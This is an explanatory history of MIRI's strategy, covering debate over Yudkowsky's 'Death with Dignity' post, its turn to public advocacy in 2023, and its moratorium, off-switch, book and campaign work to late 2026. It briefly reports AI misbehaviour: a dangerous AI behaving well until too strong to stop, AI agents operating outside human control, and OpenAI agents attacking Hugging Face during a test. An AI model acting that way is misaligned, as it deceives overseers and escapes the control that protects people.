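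Yudkowsky concedes here that log odds are not the real goal, which resolves the incoherence, but his defence of the rule of thumb is less complete. The objector noted that if people expect their log odds to keep rising, they should already believe that survival is more likely. A well-calibrated probability already takes expected gains into account, so it can't grow on average the way a gambler's wealth can from bet to bet. Yudkowsky also didn't show that later opportunities would multiply humanity's odds the way later bets multiply a bankroll.

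Often none of this matters. Someone who calculates the overall probability of survival under each plan and then converts it to log odds will rank the plans in the same order, and the conversion will only change how the numbers feel to them. Another commenter made a similar point, that people measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally.

Another commenter noticed that measuring progress in bits can mislead people who are unsure how bad things are. Suppose someone assigns a 10 percent probability to a hopeful case, in which the chance of survival is 50 percent, and a 90 percent probability to a bleak case, in which it is 0.1 percent. A project that adds one bit only in the hopeful case raises the overall probability of survival by about 1.7 percentage points. A project that adds one bit only in the bleak case raises it by 0.09 points, but scores nine times as high in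 expected bits. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the first project. Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable assumptions applies to people who talk themselves into believing the hopeful case, not to those who keep it at 10 percent and act accordingly.

### What MIRI said the title meant

The post's 1 April date caused a lot of confusion, and Yudkowsky encouraged it. Near the end, the questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he answers, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get desperate enough. Asked which version to believe, he says to find out what is true. One commenter said this would be a lie if he already thought matters were that desperate. He replied that a false statement isn't a lie when everyone knows it is false, particularly on 1 April. But readers plainly did not know, and one asked whether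 Death with Dignity was MIRI's policy.

Bensinger answered in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. As far as he knew, the only jokes were the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. The rest gave Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style and described a way of thinking that Yudkowsky had found motivating. Bensinger thought the title was funny partly because it made no sense, since neither a belief that doom is likely nor a mental device for coping with that belief is a strategy.

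He then went through five things the title might mean and called only one true: a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low and would make decisions accordingly. He said it was false that everyone on the research team put the chance below about 5 percent, or that MIRI would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. He also said MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and was not committing itself to stay pessimistic if the situation improved.

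Even read correctly, "Death with Dignity" described little that was new. According to the Financial Times, Soares had put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5 percent in 2014, before he ran MIRI. His estimate rose to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, but later fell again. MIRI's researchers could also choose their own directions without approval from him or Yudkowsky.

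To show the range of opinion among staff, Bensinger pointed to a survey he had run in May 2021 (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger 2021). He asked respondents how likely it was that the future would lose a very large part of its potential value because AI systems did not do, or did not optimise for, what the people using them intended. The five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. The median across all 44 respondents was 30 percent.

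The MIRI figures are high, but they do not show agreement within MIRI that survival was out of reach. Three of the five respondents left at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding that kind of loss. The one who answered 66 percent put only 26 percent on a similar loss from too little technical safety research, since the loss could have other causes, such as developers ignoring a working solution. The question also covers more than extinction, because humanity could survive and still have a far worse future than it might have had. The sample is very small. Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and optimists or pessimists may have been more likely to reply. The survey was also almost a year old when he cited it, though he did not think the range of views had changed much.

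The post therefore did not commit MIRI to a budget, programme or change of staff. It expressed the outlook of MIRI's leaders and a standard of conduct, whose one practical consequence was more candour about the problem. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had become less sure what technical work would help, and so put more hope in people talking candidly and thinking clearly about the problem. The post said that trying not to alarm people had not worked.

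When someone entering the field asked Yudkowsky for advice, he had none, because it wasn't clear to him what still made a difference. Bensinger suggested making AI systems easier to understand, working out in advance which surprises might be hopeful and how to recognise them, and building skilled teams that could take advantage of them. These suggestions were closer to a strategy than anything in the post. He also said MIRI was overdue for a proper strategy update, which it published in January 2024.

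### Morale and reputation

The best-known reply came from the commenter AI_WAIFU, who rejected the idea with an obscenity and expected to fight much harder for a future worth having than for dignity, whatever the odds. Bensinger thought both attitudes guard against real mistakes, because Yudkowsky's helps people who might lose touch with reality and AI_WAIFU's helps people who might lose the will to work. He advised readers to use whichever worked for them.

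Readers reported that the post discouraged some people and motivated others. One knew three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to put it out of their minds. A computer science student at MIT said it had persuaded two of a group of three friends not to work on AI. Someone else had finally decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no solution. Another commenter, based on occasional conversations with newcomers, said they would not be surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of the post. These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show whether the post drew more people into the field than it drove away.

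Critics also worried about how the post looked to outsiders. One said their brother already dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky seemed like an alarmist with a cult around him. A later visitor, who found the post by searching for AI risk, expected most outsiders to read only the title and opening summary. The complaint is fair, because the opening says survival is unattainable and the qualifications come thousands of words later. Including Bensinger's clarification in the post would have prevented much of the confusion.

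### "Play to your outs"

The most developed alternative accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but changed its name. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind cannot win by limiting the damage, so a good player works out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish found the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing, and it made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death, whereas a card player looking for outs is still trying to win. He insisted that he was not telling people to bet on one unlikely scheme, and said that those who knew of no outs should spend their time looking for some.

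Several people replied that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody working on AI knows all the ways things could go well. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. A drastic plan to delay AI can look rational to someone who unknowingly assumes that no one else will find a better way. One of them added that it is much easier to design a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so the harm done by even a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh the good done by many who drew the right one.

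Ladish accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and named Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is not very reassuring, since the group's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. His point about motivation had better support, because a leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

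Another reader thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan but that Ladish's would not work for large groups, because a hundred people each pursuing their own outs would get in one another's way. A defender of Yudkowsky's version argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave no chance of survival. Yudkowsky's phrase works better when nobody knows of an out, because it makes caution the default. Ladish was very confident only that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for Ladish personally.

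LessWrong writers were still linking to Ladish's post in 2026, for example in an August FAQ on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement of humans to help. Some people in the field have become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. That is a gain of about three and a half bits in log odds of survival. But Transformer argued that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

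## Why did MIRI turn to public argument in 2023?

For a long time, the prevailing view at MIRI was that people should not say much about how powerful AI could become, because others would get excited and build it faster. Gretta Duleba, who joined as communications manager in 2023, wrote in the comments on MIRI's October leadership announcement (MIRI, 2023) that many of her colleagues had given up this view. AI was already attracting so much energy and attention, she said, that keeping quiet no longer helped. She encouraged people who understood the danger to tell their friends and families. "I think it's time to freak them out," she wrote. One reader was surprised, because they had declined to help with a popular book on AI safety for fear of spreading the idea that AI could become so powerful.

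MIRI began speaking out before it had much hope of success. According to a staff member in the same comments, MIRI had joined the calls to stop building AGI by late December 2022, mostly on general principle and "for lack of any better ideas". It became optimistic about policy during 2023.

### What changed

Bourgon explained the turn in January 2024, in MIRI's first strategy update since Soares gave up on the 2017 programme in December 2020. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected and made them think that AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. But the models also made the subject easier to explain. Duleba thought that AGI no longer sounded like distant science fiction to people who had tried GPT-4.

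The public's reaction surprised MIRI more. MIRI was used to people in the technology industry dismissing its arguments, and had wrongly assumed that everyone else would too. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and in March he wrote an article for TIME. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Page views show curiosity rather than agreement, but Duleba said, without giving figures, that seven months of media appearances and polling had also shown the public to be far more receptive than MIRI expected.

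Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also warned publicly about the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In December 2023, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI risk. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI leading to catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year. MIRI had already announced its new priorities, so the forum could only confirm the decision. In his *Written statement* to the senators, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studies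 the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

### The moratorium and the "off switch"

Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, responded to an open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. An international agreement would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and the limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. Governments would track sales of the chips used for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

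As long as governments lacked the will to do this, MIRI's second-best proposal was an "off switch". Governments would build the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or halt the whole field, if they later decided it was necessary. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI also asked AI companies to prepare for this. It wanted international controls on computing power that were strong enough to stop any dangerous development, and procedures that people could carry out quickly.

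Governments could agree to an off switch even if they doubted they would ever need it, so it is much easier to persuade them to accept one than to accept a moratorium. But someone would still have to decide to use it in time. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, in which case they might get no warning.

MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent and thought it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Bourgon admitted that regulators might have trouble telling when that point had come. Soares therefore suggested that researchers work instead on making people smarter, or on whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind as software). He thought the risks were much lower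 and success easier to recognise. A reader of the update objected that even the nicest person, if made superintelligent and left running for what felt like millions of years, could destroy humanity by accident.

### New leaders and low morale

In October 2023, MIRI announced that Bourgon had become chief executive, a change it had tried out from February and made official in June. Soares became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected how much weight his views already carried. Technical research continued but was "no longer our top priority". The three men disagreed about which research was most promising, so the board gave each his own research budget, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organisation. Almost three years after dropping the 2017 programme, MIRI still had no research plan that all its leaders believed in.

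Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had since opened up new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. In the comments, Bourgon said more candidly that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their favourite research directions and found nothing to replace them. He said their open despair had been rough on the organisation, and he hoped to "rally the troops".

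A commenter asked why MIRI thought displaying despair would work better than maintaining good morale, as most organisations try to do. Someone else replied that optimists had kept avoiding the arguments until a few people decided to be extremely blunt. That is a reason to be blunt with outsiders, but it doesn't explain how despair would help the staff, and Bourgon evidently thought it hadn't helped them.

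### Why bet on governments?

The January 2024 update set three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. The third was to keep funding a range of research, including work that would help with policy and communications.

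MIRI had previously put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement would obviously be hard to get and enforce. It changed its mind because it became less hopeful about technical work and more hopeful about persuasion. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

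MIRI therefore had to show only that trying to persuade governments was a better use of its time than more research, not that governments would probably act. The evidence for this was thin, since a popular article and an attentive group of senators were weak signs that rival powers would sign and enforce a treaty. MIRI's second argument did not depend on quick success. If a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed politicians, they could build on existing laws and ideas.

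In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52. These timelines left little time for either alignment research or a treaty. But a successful treaty would delay AGI, and MIRI had become more pessimistic that alignment research would succeed unless policy gave it more time.

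### Objections and replies

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had recently hired to manage its research, published her dissent in a footnote to the update. She supported the push on communications and policy in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for experiments, and she wanted technical work that would help regulators, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. In her view, scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed strong technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

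Duleba had already answered a similar point in October. She said that MIRI's public message was nowhere near the frontier of research, and that reporters often asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Nobody needed a research background to answer that. This is a good reply for journalists, but Thiergart had a more expert audience in mind. MIRI later moved some way towards Thiergart's position by building a Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. The unplugging question also needed more than a quick answer. In autumn 2026 MIRI published a memo on it, warning that AI agents would probably soon be able to operate outside human control.

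The most familiar complaint was about the airstrike sentence in Yudkowsky's TIME article. A commenter on the leadership announcement thought that he was right to be clear about what enforcement might require, but that the wording had made him easy to attack and mock. Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before she joined MIRI, agreed. She said they had not anticipated the reaction and would probably have made the meaning clearer if they had. "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake," she wrote. Her concession was about the wording, not the policy. Any ban of this kind needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to comply, and Yudkowsky proposed force as a last resort.

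The same commenter thought MIRI might need a policy division, since Congress was unusually keen to learn about AI. Duleba replied that MIRI's tax status as a 501(c)(3) charity limited how much of its budget, including salaries, it could spend on policy work, so it advised allied organisations such as the Center for AI Policy instead. The commenter correctly pointed out that MIRI could set up a sister organisation under different tax rules, as other charities do, so the law was not the main obstacle. A colleague of Duleba's gave a better reason for caution, saying that talking directly to policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". Readers of the January update had the same worry, because MIRI had hired people for technical research. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work.

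MIRI became less cautious. By December 2025, according to MIRI (2025), Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were themselves doing most of MIRI's work with policymakers and national security officials. Some people in government and at think tanks had told the team that its papers were useful.

### "Shut it down"

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It feared that ordinary politics would weaken any strong law into an ineffective compromise, and it thought politicians would pass strong laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

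Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save up credibility. She refused, partly because many other groups were already doing that. She said some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version of their views. She accepted that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term, but expected its reputation for honesty to survive.

MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers and the general public. It also wanted to keep arguing with technical experts, who would hold it to a high standard. It planned lasting material, such as a book and a new website, and quick responses to the news that would lead people to it. MIRI would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities or try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time was already a bottleneck, and MIRI hoped to find another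 spokesperson.

A month later, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that the research would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

One commenter asked what a pause was for if MIRI would not support the research that people were supposed to do during it. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The reply leaves most of the commenter's objection unanswered, because a long pause might allow time for research that is too slow for a nine-year deadline. The split may not have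 been bad for the research, though. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than working for an organisation that did not believe in its work.

Critics also complained that MIRI neglected informed sceptics, such as the researcher Matthew Barnett. A defender answered that MIRI should address undecided policymakers first. But policymakers also hear from experts who disagree with MIRI, so it cannot put off answering them for long.

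### The book and the advertising campaign

In May 2025, MIRI's governance researchers compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In one, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do now. In another, the United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. In a third, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The researchers found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all three, and recommended the fourth, in which countries build an off switch and use it to halt development. They published a draft of an international agreement that November.

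Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Reviewers were divided. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book offered too little empirical evidence for its conclusion. The three have a stake in the debate because they work at Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. MIRI said that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but that it was too early to know whether they would act.

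The new strategy did not make MIRI much larger. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, after spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. Its median forecast for 2026 was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, a category that included most of its governance work. MIRI (2024) had put off a fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves. It held one in December 2025 and raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

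Some potential donors wanted to know what the money had achieved, and one asked in the fundraiser's comments for a list of projects with their costs and effects. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation published some lists of its work, and that secrecy was not why they were incomplete.

In 2026 MIRI tried to reach people who had never thought about extinction. It launched a daily news service. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) said the service would also cover jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, in the hope that readers would become more open to MIRI's views on the long-term risks. In November MIRI began an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks as terms and conditions that AI companies have accepted on everyone's behalf.

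In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user rcc doubted that the campaign's film would persuade newcomers, because it says that superintelligence threatens everything people love but doesn't explain why. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone. The film can work as an invitation to read more, which was always part of MIRI's plan. But rcc's criticism matters more for MIRI than for most campaigners, because MIRI's strategy depends on people understanding the argument.

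MIRI's leaders have not become much more hopeful about the danger itself. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing statement of its position, says that its researchers could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were two decades away. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

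### Governments in late 2026

Governments now take the danger more seriously than they did in 2023, but no major power has agreed to a halt. In September 2026 world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, which is close to MIRI's off switch. But Senator Bernie Sanders said in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said that practical solutions were needed. It is hard to know how much MIRI contributed. Public interest did not grow steadily after its campaign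 began, and the podcast *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how interest faded after the alarm of 2023. Events that MIRI did not cause contributed a lot to the recent attention. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Other campaigners, including Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, are making the same demand as MIRI. Bourgon had predicted in January 2024 that a serious but survivable incident might make governments more willing to act, and MIRI had a draft agreement ready when the incidents happened.
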